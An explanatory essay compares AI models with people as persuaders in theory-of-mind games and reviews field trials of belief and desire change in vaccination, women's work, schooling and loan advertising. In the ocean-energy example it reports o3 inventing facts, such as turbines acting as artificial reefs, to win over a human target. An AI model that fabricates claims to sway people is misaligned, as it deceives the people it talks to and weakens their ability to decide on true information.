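The 2026 study compares people with o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. The persuaders faced three kinds of target:

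- A bot with assigned values. It answers questions about what it knows and likes but never volunteers anything, and only relevant facts can change its choice.
- A person playing a role, with assigned values and the same partial knowledge as the bot.
- A person acting on their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey before the game.

The table gives the share of games in which the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

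| Target | Target's mind | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Bot | Shown | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned values | Shown | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with own values | Shown | 54% | 94% |

With the bot, people did significantly better than o3 when the bot's mind was hidden and significantly worse when it was shown. With human targets, o3 had the higher success rate throughout, but its lead was significant only in the shown condition. In the hidden condition, the p-values were 0.10 with assigned values and 0.58 with people's own values.

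The results for the bot come from about 200 games per condition for each kind of persuader. Those for human targets come from far fewer, because Moore and colleagues left out every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values. They kept 184 of the 366 completed games with assigned values, and 146 of the 370 with people's own values. Targets made their first choice before they received any messages, so o3 cannot have influenced which games were left out. But its 94% success rate comes from only 18 games, 17 of them successes, and one more failure would have lowered it to 89%.

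Some results for people with their own values also depend on these exclusions. When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back in, o3's lead in the hidden condition became significant. Its improvement from the hidden to the shown condition was no longer significant, and seeing the target's mind no longer helped o3 significantly more than it helped people. The lead of 94% to 54% is significant with or without the exclusions, but with the games excluded it narrowly misses significance after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.051).

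The exclusions are also evidence that the survey was a poor guide to what the targets wanted. Their first choices matched its prediction in only 39% of games, and choosing at random among the three proposals would have matched it a third of the time.

### Causal and associative persuaders

Moore and colleagues explain the results for the bot with their distinction between causal and associative theory of mind. A causal persuader notices which of the target's beliefs and values are unknown, asks about them, and works out which facts would change the choice. Being shown the target's beliefs and values should make little difference to this persuader, who can learn them by asking. An associative persuader matches available cues to arguments that usually go with success, which should work well only when the important cues are already on the screen.

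On this account, people are causal persuaders, since they did about equally well in both conditions. The jump from 6% to 65% suggests that o3 is an associative persuader. The numbers of questions and facts per game in the hidden condition also fit this account.

| Target | Questions from people | Questions from o3 | Facts from people | Facts from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
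| Person with assigned values | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Person with own values | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

o3 asked the bot fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. It did no better than someone revealing five facts at random, who would win 7.4% of the time. In one game, o3 sent three messages praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and increasing public trust, both of which the bot disliked, before asking whether the bot cared about either.

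The human results are weaker evidence of planning than they first appear. People who plan should find the game easier when the answers to all their questions are on the screen, but the success rate was 22% in this shown condition and 29% in the hidden one. The 22% rate is not much better than the 17% expected from picking two missing facts at random. People in the shown condition still asked the bot 3.4 questions per game, although they could already see the answers.

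Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants struggled with the instructions, since a persuader may have to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. Some participants never persuaded the bot in five games, while others succeeded every time. Because of an error, the researchers had to rerun the shown condition later, so they did not recruit the two groups at the same time. The results show that some people can plan in this way, but give little evidence of how common the ability is.

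Association alone also seems unlikely to have gotten o3 to 65%. To win in the shown condition, o3 had to find the facts that would lead a target with given values to make a different choice. Grace does the same when she works out what to tell Harold about the food truck. Moore and colleagues agree that the shown condition takes some planned intervention. They argue that o3 could have managed it with the rule that targets choose whatever best satisfies their preferences. But that rule is close to the belief–desire model itself. However, o3 clearly failed to find out what the bot believed and wanted.

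### Why the models did not ask

The 2025 study offers some clues about this failure. It used the same human data but tested an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, o1-preview. The model succeeded in 78% of games in the shown condition but only about 20% in the hidden one. Moore and colleagues then changed the hidden game in four ways to see what would help.

When o1-preview read an example of a successful game before playing, its success rate rose to 60%. When it had to choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, its success rate rose to 80%, about the same as in the shown condition. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences led to more questions but did not improve its results. It also asked more questions when the instructions described the target as an automated system and avoided words such as "think" and "believe". Each version had only 20 games,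 so these figures are rough.

Moore and colleagues conclude that the models do not represent other minds as people do, because knowing what to ask requires a model of the person one is asking. But the 80% is hard to explain if o1-preview had no such model, since it chose useful questions and used the answers once asking was one of two explicit options. A more modest explanation is that it did not consider gathering information before acting, which could also happen in a task that involves no minds. Researchers could test this by having models repair a machine whose settings they can see only on request. In the 2026 study, Moore and colleagues accept that limits in multi-step planning, working memory or keeping track of who knows what could also explain o3's results.

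Another possibility is that the bot misled the models by not volunteering information. Human conversation usually follows what the philosopher Paul Grice called the cooperative principle, which leads speakers to offer relevant information without being asked. The bot breaks this principle by replying only that it is a perfectly rational agent, unless a message reveals a fact or asks about its knowledge or values. Language models learn mostly from cooperative conversation, so they may be poorly prepared for such a partner. But the human persuaders were also used to cooperative partners, and they adapted better.

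The bot also sometimes misses what persuaders tell it, because it relies on another language model, GPT-4o, to recognise facts and questions. In a check of 74 messages, a human reader judged that 34 contained a fact, and GPT-4o missed the fact in 8 of those. This problem affects people and o3 alike, so it probably does not explain the difference between them.

Testing o3 with a bot that volunteers its information and preferences, but keeps its fixed values, would help to separate these explanations. If o3 did well, its main difficulty would be getting information from a target that doesn't volunteer it. The 2026 study replaced the bot with people, which changed much more than how talkative the target was.

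### How people were persuaded without planning

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind. With human targets, o3 asked hardly any questions in the hidden condition but still persuaded about half of them. Human persuaders also asked far fewer questions than they had asked the bot, and did slightly better.

Human targets reduced the need for planning by volunteering information. In one game, a target who preferred another proposal told o3 that it was good for animal welfare and student choice. Such remarks make the hidden condition more like the shown one, in which o3 excels.

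That cannot be the whole explanation. Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation with a role-playing target. In the hidden condition, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was a person or o3. If the persuaders had picked the right facts based on what targets volunteered, those facts would have convinced the bot too.

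The targets were not simply careless, either. With assigned values, they made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games. In another 20%, they made a different choice that was just as good, given what they had learned. In the remaining 19%, they chose better for themselves than the bot would have.

Trusting the persuader can be a sensible strategy in this game. In the example with proposals A, B and C, A is worth 1 to the target and C is worth 0 once all the facts are known. A target who trusts the persuader therefore does better than the bot, which sticks with C until it has both of the facts it needs. People may also have agreed to the persuader's proposal when they were indifferent, whereas the bot always breaks ties in favour of its earlier preference.

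Moore and colleagues suggest that when people acted on their own values, persuaders also changed how much those people cared about each attribute. They base this on the gap between how often persuaders succeeded and how often the same conversations would have convinced the bot. For o3, the gap was 49 percentage points with assigned values and 54 with people's own. For human persuaders, the gaps were 34 and 41 points.

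This is weak evidence that anyone's desires changed. The increases are small, and the second figure in each pair depends on a survey that barely predicted what people would choose. Repeating the survey after the game would have been a more direct test, but Moore and colleagues did not do this.

New beliefs could also explain the gap. In a game about ocean energy, o3 knew only whether each proposal would increase or decrease energy production, the health of marine ecosystems and the income of coastal communities. It made up further details, telling the target that the proposal o3 preferred used slow turbines that would act as artificial reefs, and that 2% of the revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The target kept asking for details and eventually chose that proposal. Someone who believed these inventions could change their choice without caring any more about the sea. The bot would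 have ignored the inventions, so they would widen the gap just as a change in values would.

Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 persuaded people through the amount of information it gave them. Their analysis offers little support for this. The number of different facts a persuader revealed was not significantly related to success with either kind of human target. Among targets with assigned values, longer messages were associated with less success. However, o3's messages were nearly three times as long as people's, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the other differences between o3 and people.

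The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, describes two ways a target can process a message. A target who is willing and able to think the message through ("elaboration") takes the central route and weighs the arguments. On the peripheral route, the target relies on cues such as how confident or expert the speaker seems. This route takes less effort, and Moore and colleagues describe it as people's default.

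Either route can change a belief or a desire. Anne may conclude that the post office is closed because she examined a notice, or because the person who told her sounded sure. The two-route model therefore adds how much work the target does before changing their mind, which the belief–desire model leaves out. The bot behaves like a target that can only take the central route, since only relevant facts affect its choice.

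Moore and colleagues predict that people may be better than o3 at persuading targets who are more reflective, because people can fit their arguments to what those targets believe and want. Nobody has tested this prediction in MindGames, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that trials of tailored messages have had mixed results.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published MindGames results for models newer than o3, which is more than a year and a half old. Related tests suggest that newer models are much better at choosing actions based on what others believe.

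Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters from room to room, rather than by talking to them. One goal was for Olivia to believe that a laptop was in the break room when it was at reception. The solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Some goals concerned what one character believed about another's beliefs, and some combined up to three such tasks.

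Slater and colleagues gave six models 600 tasks each. Forty people, who had first passed two practice tasks, did 15 tasks each by dragging pictures on a screen. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform people. Its advantage came from goals that involved a false belief, which it achieved about 80% of the time and people about 55%. The next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 48% of the time. When the goal was for every belief to be true, GPT-5 and people both succeeded nearly 90% of the time.

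People and all the models had more trouble creating false beliefs than true ones. A persuader can create a true belief just by letting the character see how things are, but to create a false one, the persuader must also keep the character from seeing what happens next.

GPT-5 was less consistent than people across the five settings, which included a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. Its success rate typically varied by about 5 percentage points from one setting to another, compared with about 1 point for people. The underlying tasks were the same in every setting, so the model may have relied partly on associations with particular words. Slater and colleagues add that they cannot tell from their results whether GPT-5 solved the tasks the way people do.

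They also asked the models ordinary questions about who believed what in stories with the same structure. GPT-5 achieved 74 of the false-belief goals despite getting at least one question about the matching story wrong, and failed to achieve 62 others despite answering every question correctly. Tests of prediction can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate a model's ability to plan. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) also reports a large gap between models' performance on story-based tests and in live interaction.

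These tasks are more like the shown condition of MindGames than the hidden one. The characters go wherever the model sends them, and their beliefs follow from what they have seen, so the model doesn't need to ask what they believe. Their desires don't matter to the task. GPT-5's success shows that it can plan how to change a belief, but not that it can discover a stranger's values or change what someone does by combining a belief with a desire.

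*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models ask when they should. In its game, characters see objects going into containers, and sometimes leave the room while someone moves the objects. The player then learns who will have to name the contents of a container to win a point, and can first ask a question, tell someone something or do nothing. The player loses half a point for asking or telling, so it should ask only when its own information may be out of date, and tell only when a teammate needs to know.

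Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect at recognising both others' beliefs and their own ignorance. When they had to act at once, none did much better than chance at recognising their own ignorance. Reasoning helped most when the right choice was to say nothing.

o3's two mistakes with the bot were asking too little and revealing too much. These results suggest that the best reasoning models might now avoid both. But Ackerman's game makes these mistakes easier to avoid. Its rules state that asking is an option, much like the version of MindGames in which o1-preview succeeded 80% of the time. The player also asks only where an object is, whereas a persuader in MindGames has to find out what the target likes.

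### Dialogue systems that track beliefs and desires

Some researchers build persuasive systems that explicitly record what the target believes and wants, rather than testing whether a model does so by itself. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers the target's desire from what they say, then infers the beliefs behind that desire, and then chooses one of nine strategies, such as giving an example or asking about a concern. With this method, the small model Qwen3-8B predicted beliefs 22.8% better than GPT-5 and strategies 17.0% better, but desires only 1.2% better.

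These figures measure how well the system's answers matched labels on 504 existing conversations, not whether it can persuade anyone. The labels also don't separate desire from belief. "Desire" means whether the target is currently willing, hesitant or unwilling to accept the proposal. The annotators inferred this from the target's positive and negative statements, so someone who said only good things about an activity counted as wanting to do it. They then recorded the same statements as the target's beliefs. A persuader who relied on these labels could not tell a person who doubts that exercise works from one who does not care about getting fit.

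Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion itself in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, but only of simulated people. Another language model plays each target, following a hidden profile. One target may have a firm belief that only evidence can shift, while another resists any kind of pressure. The persuader has to work out from the conversation which kind of target it faces.

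After each reply, the researchers put three yes-or-no questions to a copy of the target, which they then discard. They ask whether the persuader has understood its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it has become more open to the proposal. Each answer gets a score equal to the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". If B is the average score, the persuader's reward for turn t is

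(B_t − B_(t−1)) / 2.

For example, a message that raises the average from 0.2 to 0.5 earns 0.15. The persuader therefore gets credit for the particular messages that helped, as well as a larger reward at the end if the target accepts.

A small model trained in this way won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The same model trained without the turn-by-turn reward reached at most 35.8%, and untrained models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, reached at most 25.8%. Targets rarely rejected any of these persuaders outright, and the persuaders differed mainly in how many of their conversations ended without a decision.

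Tracking how the target reacts therefore made the persuader more effective, at least with simulated targets. But the three questions do not distinguish a change in belief from a change in desire. A target could become more open to an exercise programme because it now expects the programme to work, or because it now cares more about being fit, and the persuader would earn the same reward either way.

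## Field trials of changing beliefs and changing desires

Decisions outside the laboratory usually have several consequences that matter to the person making them. A parent deciding whether to have a child vaccinated may think about measles, a sore arm and a side effect that a neighbour mentioned. The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen proposed a formula for how such beliefs add up to an attitude, meaning how favourable someone is towards an action:

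A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

Here b is how likely the person thinks each consequence is, and e is how good or bad it would be. Each term multiplies a belief by something like a desire, as p × v does, but adding the terms lets an attractive consequence make up for an unattractive one.

These made-up figures describe one parent's attitude to a measles vaccine, with e running from −3 to 3.

| Consequence | b | e | b × e |
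|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from measles | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| A sore arm and a bad night | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| A serious side effect | 0.2 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Autism | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

Suppose a leaflet explains that the claim about autism has been discredited, and the parent's belief in it falls by half, to 0.05. The total rises only from 1.0 to 1.15, because the belief was contributing little to the parent's attitude. If the parent had started out 0.8 sure that the vaccine causes autism, the total would have been −1.1, and halving that belief would have raised the total to 0.1.

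Fishbein and Cappella (2006) apply the same idea to health campaigns. They add that perceived norms (what one thinks other people do or expect) and self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to act) also depend on beliefs.

On this theory, we cannot tell from a change in attitude whether a persuader changed a belief or a desire. The leaflet lowers one value of b, but a story about a child in hospital might make the parent just as favourable by raising a value of e.

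### Correcting what men believe about their neighbours

In October 2017, 500 married men aged 18 to 35 came to a hotel in Riyadh in groups of about 30, each from one area of the city. In an anonymous survey, 87% of them agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only 63% of the others in the room would agree.

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) then showed a random half of the men how many people in their group had agreed. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the figures, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of the others.

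The whole increase came from the men who had guessed too low, along with a few who had guessed exactly right. Among them, 33.5% of those who saw the figures chose the service, compared with 21.4% of those who did not see them. Among men who had guessed too high, 28.2% of those who saw the figures chose it, compared with 30.9% of those who did not see them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This pattern is consistent with the information helping only people who underestimate their neighbours' support. But the difference in effect between the two groups is not statistically significant (p = 0.115), so it is only suggestive.

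Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again. The corrected belief had lasted. Men who had seen the figures guessed that 57% of their neighbours supported women working outside the home, while the other men guessed 44%. Those who had seen the figures also reported more activity by their wives.

| Wife's activity outside the home, as reported by the husband | Did not see the figures | Saw the figures |
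|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Had an interview | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Was employed | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The increases in applications and interviews are significant, but the increase in employment is not. A husband's new belief can lead his wife to apply for a job, but an employer still has to offer her one.

Under the graded rule, the news probably reduced what the men expected to lose by acting. A man who thinks his neighbours disapprove of working wives expects to lose their respect if his wife takes a job. Bursztyn and colleagues think this is the main explanation, because most of the men already supported women's right to work. They did not ask for the men's own opinions again after showing them the figures, so they cannot rule out that some changed their minds. However, the estimated effect was the same among men who had been in favour from the start.

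A man could also agree that women should be allowed to work and still have reasons not to want his own wife to take a job. Even after seeing the correct figures, about two thirds of the men preferred $5. A later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women working, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family.

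In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job. They could make calls from home or interview people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. All had already shown interest in the home-based work. The company told some, chosen at random, that 82% of young married Saudi men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to work there from 15% to 26%. Everyone was offered the higher pay, so it cannot explain the difference. Because these women wanted paid work, this is the clearer case of a new belief combining with an existing desire.

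### Telling boys what school is worth

The same change in belief can affect behaviour in one group but not in another. In *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, Jensen (2010) studied 2,250 boys in the Dominican Republic in eighth grade, the last year of compulsory school. Men in their thirties who had finished secondary school earned about 1,300 pesos (41%) more a month than those who had stopped after primary school. The boys expected a difference of only 329 pesos on average, and 42% expected none.

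At randomly chosen schools, interviewers ended the survey by reading out the real averages. Four to six months later, boys at these schools had raised their estimates of what secondary school was worth by 367 pesos more than boys at the other schools. Over the next four years, they completed 0.20 more years of schooling than the other boys.

Jensen then divided the boys by household income. The table shows how much boys who heard the averages differed from boys who did not.

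| | Poorer half | Better-off half |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the expected monthly gain from secondary school | +344 pesos | +386 pesos |
| Years of schooling completed | +0.04 | +0.33 |
| Share who finished secondary school | −1 percentage point | +5 percentage points |

Boys in both halves came to believe that school paid better, but only the better-off boys stayed in school detectably longer. Jensen thinks this is because poor families could not afford to keep a son in school and could not borrow against his future earnings. He urges caution because he had not designed the trial to compare income groups. A rough calculation from his standard errors also supports caution, since a gap this large in years of schooling would arise by luck about 7% of the time.

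Jensen did not measure how much the boys wanted to earn more. Most of them presumably did, and nothing the interviewers read out gave them a reason to want it more. If so, the poorer boys believed that schooling would raise their earnings and wanted to earn more, but still left school because they lacked the means to stay.

Jensen also used the trial to estimate that a change in belief produces about 0.63 years of schooling for every 1,000 pesos. That figure is correct only if the intervention was surgical, and it may not have been, because a boy could have taken the speech as a hint that educated adults expected him to stay in school.

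Whatever the right figure is, the message was far from enough to get all the boys through secondary school. About 70% of them did not finish. Among boys who hadn't heard the averages, those who expected 1,000 pesos more from secondary school were about nine percentage points more likely to finish it, other things being equal. The message also did not fully correct the boys' beliefs. Afterwards they expected a gain of 765 pesos a month, well short of 1,300.

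### A correction that did not help

In 2011, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to receive one of four messages about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), or a text about feeding birds (*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, 2014). One message explained that there is no good evidence that the vaccine causes autism. The other three were a description of the diseases' symptoms and dangers, a mother's account of her baby's stay in hospital with measles, and photographs of sick children.

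The first message, which corrected the claim that some vaccines cause autism, cut the odds of a parent agreeing more strongly with that claim by 45%. But parents who read it were less likely to say they would give MMR to a future child. The drop was mostly among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines. Their estimated chance of answering "very likely" was 70% after the text about birds and 45% after the correction.

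Nyhan and colleagues suggest that these parents defended their attitude by thinking of other objections. The expectancy-value formula shows how this could work. If the leaflet in the earlier example reminded the parent of a further worry, with b = 0.2 and e = −3, the total would fall from 1.15 to 0.55, lower than before the parent read anything. The researchers did not ask parents what came to mind, so this explanation is a guess.

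The researchers had predicted that the correction would make reluctant parents less willing to vaccinate. They had also predicted that it would strengthen those parents' false belief, but it did not. The difference in how the least and most favourable parents responded is statistically significant but very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 57 for the odds ratio. The parents also reported only their intentions for a hypothetical future child, and nobody checked what they later did.

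None of the four messages made parents in any group significantly more willing to vaccinate. Parents who liked vaccines had little room to become more willing. For the others, the belief about autism may not have been the main obstacle. Even in the least favourable third, only about 9% of parents who had read about birds strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism, so correcting that belief could not have persuaded many people. That explains why intentions didn't rise, but not why they fell.

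The messages about disease show how hard it is to change only one belief or desire. The mother's story should have made measles more frightening, but it also raised the estimated share of the least favourable parents who thought serious side effects from the vaccine very likely, from 8% to 14%. The photographs raised strong agreement that vaccines cause autism from 9% to 13%. Neither message contained any claim that vaccines were dangerous. Parents almost certainly wanted healthy children already, and making danger more vivid seems to have led some of them to want to protect their children from vaccines as well as from disease.

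### Advertising that contains no news

Economists also distinguish between changing beliefs and changing desires. In a survey of research on persuasion, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) separate belief-based models from preference-based ones. In a belief-based model, an advertisement affects sales by changing what buyers expect, such as how well a car runs or what it costs. In a preference-based model, it can affect sales even if those expectations stay the same, perhaps by making buyers enjoy being seen in the car more. A 2009 draft of the survey, *Persuasion*, called the first group "information-based". The later name is broader, because a rumour or a lie can change a belief without informing anyone.

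*What's Advertising Content Worth?* (Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple account of how changing beliefs and changing desires might work. A customer takes out a loan if the expected benefit is greater than the price. Informative advertising changes what the customer expects the benefit or the price to be. Complementary advertising makes the product itself more satisfying, as glamorous pictures might do for a watch. Persuasive advertising changes the choice without changing what the customer will really get out of the product, perhaps by making the decision feel simpler or by pushing the customer to decide today.

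In 2003, a South African company that made small, expensive loans to working people wrote to 53,194 former customers to offer them another loan. It randomly varied the interest rate and eight features of the letter. About 8.5% of the customers applied before the deadline, and three of the features made a noticeable difference.

| Change to the letter | Rise in applications (percentage points) | Cut in the monthly interest rate with the same effect (percentage points) |
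|---|---|---|
| One example of a loan instead of four | 0.68 | 2.3 |
| No suggestion of what to spend the money on | 0.59 | 2.0 |
| A photograph of a woman instead of a man | 0.57 | 2.0 |

Customers were paying an average of about 8% interest a month, so a cut of two percentage points would have reduced their interest by a quarter. Changing the photograph cost the company nothing.

The evidence for each feature is less solid than the size of these effects suggests. The researchers tested 13 variables, so even if none had any effect, there was about an even chance that at least one would look significant. A joint test of all the features gave p = 0.07 for applications and p = 0.04 for loans obtained. Other features, including a comparison with competitors' rates and a prize draw for mobile phones, had no detectable effect on applications. Bertrand and colleagues admit that they had only modest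 success in predicting which features would work, although their sample was too small to detect anything but large effects.

A lower interest rate is an incentive, so customers can respond to it without wanting money more than before. The photograph is a better candidate for a change of desire, because it gives no information about the loan. But customers might have taken it as a sign that somebody pleasant would serve them at the branch, which would be a change of belief. Bertrand and colleagues cannot formally rule this out, but they find it implausible because these customers had all borrowed from the company in the previous two years, and most had been inside a branch within the last year.

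The shorter list of examples fits neither route well. A customer who saw one loan instead of four got less information and no new reason to want cash. Earlier research on "choice overload" suggests that people put off deciding when they face a long list of options. If that happened here, the shorter list made customers who already wanted a loan less likely to delay applying. Economists could still call this effect preference-based, because it did not depend on changing expectations. Their category is therefore broader than the desire route, so a preference-based effect does not prove that anyone's desires became stronger.

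Bertrand and colleagues also grouped the features by whether they invited a quick, intuitive response or careful thought. As a group, the intuitive features had a significant effect and the others did not, as if customers had taken the peripheral route of the elaboration likelihood model. They call this result suggestive, since some of the features are hard to classify. For instance, they classed leaving out any suggested use as a careful-thought feature, on the theory that it worked by not prompting people to think.

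All of these customers had wanted a loan before, so the letters did not have to create a desire to borrow, and they still changed the behavior of fewer than one in a hundred. Of all the trials, this one comes closest to changing a desire, but it provides little evidence about how an advertiser could make a person want something new.

### From intention to action

Many studies of persuasion, like the vaccine study, measure only what people say they intend to do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that also measured behavior. In each, researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions, then compared their behavior with that of a control group.

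On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. The typical treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of untreated people, but did more of the behaviour than only about 64%. Psychologists call this difference the intention–behaviour gap. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) says that forming an intention is vital for starting something new or changing course, but that a changed intention does not guarantee changed behaviour.

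The same article warns that how well something predicts behaviour does not show how much behaviour will change if someone alters it. Conner and Norman also separate the two questions in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*. In this case, though, the two answers nearly agree. Earlier studies found an average correlation of about 0.53 between intentions and behaviour. If intentions caused behaviour to that extent, strengthening them by 0.66 standard deviations should change behaviour by about 0.66 × 0.53 = 0.35 standard deviations, almost exactly what the experiments found. The gap between the change in intentions and the change in behaviour is therefore about as large as the correlation implied, since it already left most of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

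The agreement does not prove that intentions caused the whole effect. A programme that strengthens someone's intention to exercise may also teach them how to do it or bring them into contact with people who exercise. These treatments were probably fat-handed (they changed more than intentions), so some of the 0.36 may have other causes.

*The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (Sheeran and colleagues, 2016) applies the same requirement to the causes of intentions. Most of the evidence that attitudes, norms and self-efficacy matter is correlational, so researchers need experiments in which a treatment demonstrably changes one of them. The trials in Riyadh and the Dominican Republic meet this requirement for beliefs, because the researchers measured the belief again afterwards. The loan trial doesn't, because the researchers never asked customers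 what they believed or wanted.

The gap means that people may have both the belief and the desire a persuader wants them to have and still not act. Jensen's poorer boys may have intended to stay at school. The Saudi wives who applied for jobs surely intended to work, but the increase in employment was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Which causes make good targets

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviews meta-analyses from many fields to find out which causes of behaviour are worth trying to change. According to its abstract, interventions on individuals have the least impact when they target knowledge, and progressively more when they target general skills, general attitudes, beliefs, emotions and behavioural skills, in that order. One of the researchers told Medical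 Xpress (2024) that the results could guide efforts to change behaviour that nobody has studied yet, such as mask-wearing at the start of the pandemic.

Knowledge and beliefs both count as beliefs in the belief–desire model. Their low ranking may understate how well changing beliefs works, because the averages combine people who lacked the belief with people who already had it. In Riyadh, the figures raised sign-ups by 12 percentage points among men who had underestimated their neighbours and had no detectable effect among the rest. If 90% of the men had already known the truth, the average effect would have been about 1 percentage point, and anyone who saw only that average would have concluded that such beliefs hardly matter.

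The expectancy-value formula also helps explain why knowledge ranks low. People can learn new facts about a disease or a product that concern consequences they consider unlikely or don't care about. A campaign could therefore raise quiz scores without changing any term that matters much in the formula.

So the ranking is useful to someone who knows nothing about the target. A health department planning for a whole country may be in roughly that position. The ranking is much less useful to Anne's friend, who knows that Anne has a parcel ready and that Anne is wrong about the opening hours.

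### Supplying what is missing

The belief–desire model implies that an action can be produced by finding out whether a belief or a desire is missing and supplying it. The Saudi trials fit this rule best. Most of the men supported women's right to work, most underestimated how many others did, and correcting that belief changed what some of them did. In the Dominican Republic, the rule works for the better-off boys but needs a third element, money, to account for the others. The vaccine study fits only in part. The rule can explain why correcting a rare belief won nobody over, but it does not predict that the correction would put people off. The loan letters fit worst, because the features that mattered do not seem to have supplied a belief or desire that customers lacked.

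The rule could become true by definition, because whenever a message fails, someone can say that another element must have been missing. Jensen's finding about poverty is persuasive partly because he had expected it on theoretical grounds. A fair test would first measure each person's belief and desire, then randomly assign people to have one, the other, both or neither changed. If the rule is right, among people who lack both, changing both should increase the number who act by much more than the sum of the increases from changing each alone.

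None of these trials did that. Bertrand and colleagues came close. They varied the letters and the interest rate independently in the same mailing, so they could have checked whether a photograph makes more difference when the loan is cheap. They left such combinations out of their analysis because they had no strong expectations about them.

Even a trial like that would not show why any one person acted as they did. The figures in Riyadh could have made some men less likely to sign up, even though sign-ups rose overall.

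The people whose beliefs changed may not be the people who acted differently. In Jensen's trial, 54% of the boys who heard the averages later gave a higher estimate of what school was worth, as did 27% of those who had not heard them. The boys who stayed on at school may not have been the ones who raised their estimates. Bursztyn and colleagues looked for such a connection and found that men whose guesses needed a larger correction responded more strongly, by about 7 percentage points for each standard deviation. However, the men with the lowest guesses were also more likely to oppose women working. The researchers adjusted for this, but how mistaken each man was at the start had not been randomly assigned.

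## Starting and stopping behaviour outside the laboratory

On average, American health campaigns that promote a behaviour do slightly better than those that discourage one. We might expect the opposite if preventing an action takes fewer changes than producing one.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns* (2004), Snyder, Hamilton and colleagues combined the results of 48 campaigns that each used mass media to reach a whole community, with 168,362 respondents in total. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, the campaigns changed the behaviour of about 8% of the population on average, but some kinds did much better than others.

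| Kind of campaign | Average change in the share of people doing what the campaign wanted |
|---|---|
| Any campaign that announced enforcement | 17% |
| Starting a behaviour, without enforcement | 5% |
| Stopping a behaviour, without enforcement | 3% |
| Preventing a behaviour that has not begun | 3% |

Snyder and colleagues at first found that campaigns were clearly better at getting people to start a behaviour than at getting them to stop one or keeping them from starting. Most of that difference turned out to come from enforcement messages, which warned people of penalties, for instance by announcing roadblocks where police would check seat belts. The remaining difference is only two percentage points, and it is between small groups of campaigns.

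Another problem with these figures is that the belief–desire model counts how many things have to change in one person's mind, whereas the figures count people, including those a campaign couldn't change because they were already doing what it recommended. This matters most for prevention. If 10% of a town's teenagers would otherwise take up smoking this year, a campaign that cut their odds of starting by 30% would lower that share by only 2.8 percentage points, to about 7.2%. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* (2012) reports that most studies of media campaigns aimed at young people found that the campaigns cut the odds of starting by 20% to 40%. So the 3% for prevention may reflect a substantial effect on the few teenagers who would otherwise have started. The same review found less consistent evidence that campaigns help young people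 quit.

Campaigns for and against behaviours are also hard to compare because they target different behaviours. People are asked to start wearing seat belts and to stop smoking, and cigarettes are addictive. Topic explained more variation than any other campaign characteristic that Snyder and colleagues tested. The correlation between a campaign and behaviour was 0.15 for seat belts, 0.09 for drinking less alcohol, 0.05 for smoking and 0.04 for breast and cervical cancer screening. Getting people to drink less was therefore easier than getting them to attend a screening, which is the reverse of the overall pattern.

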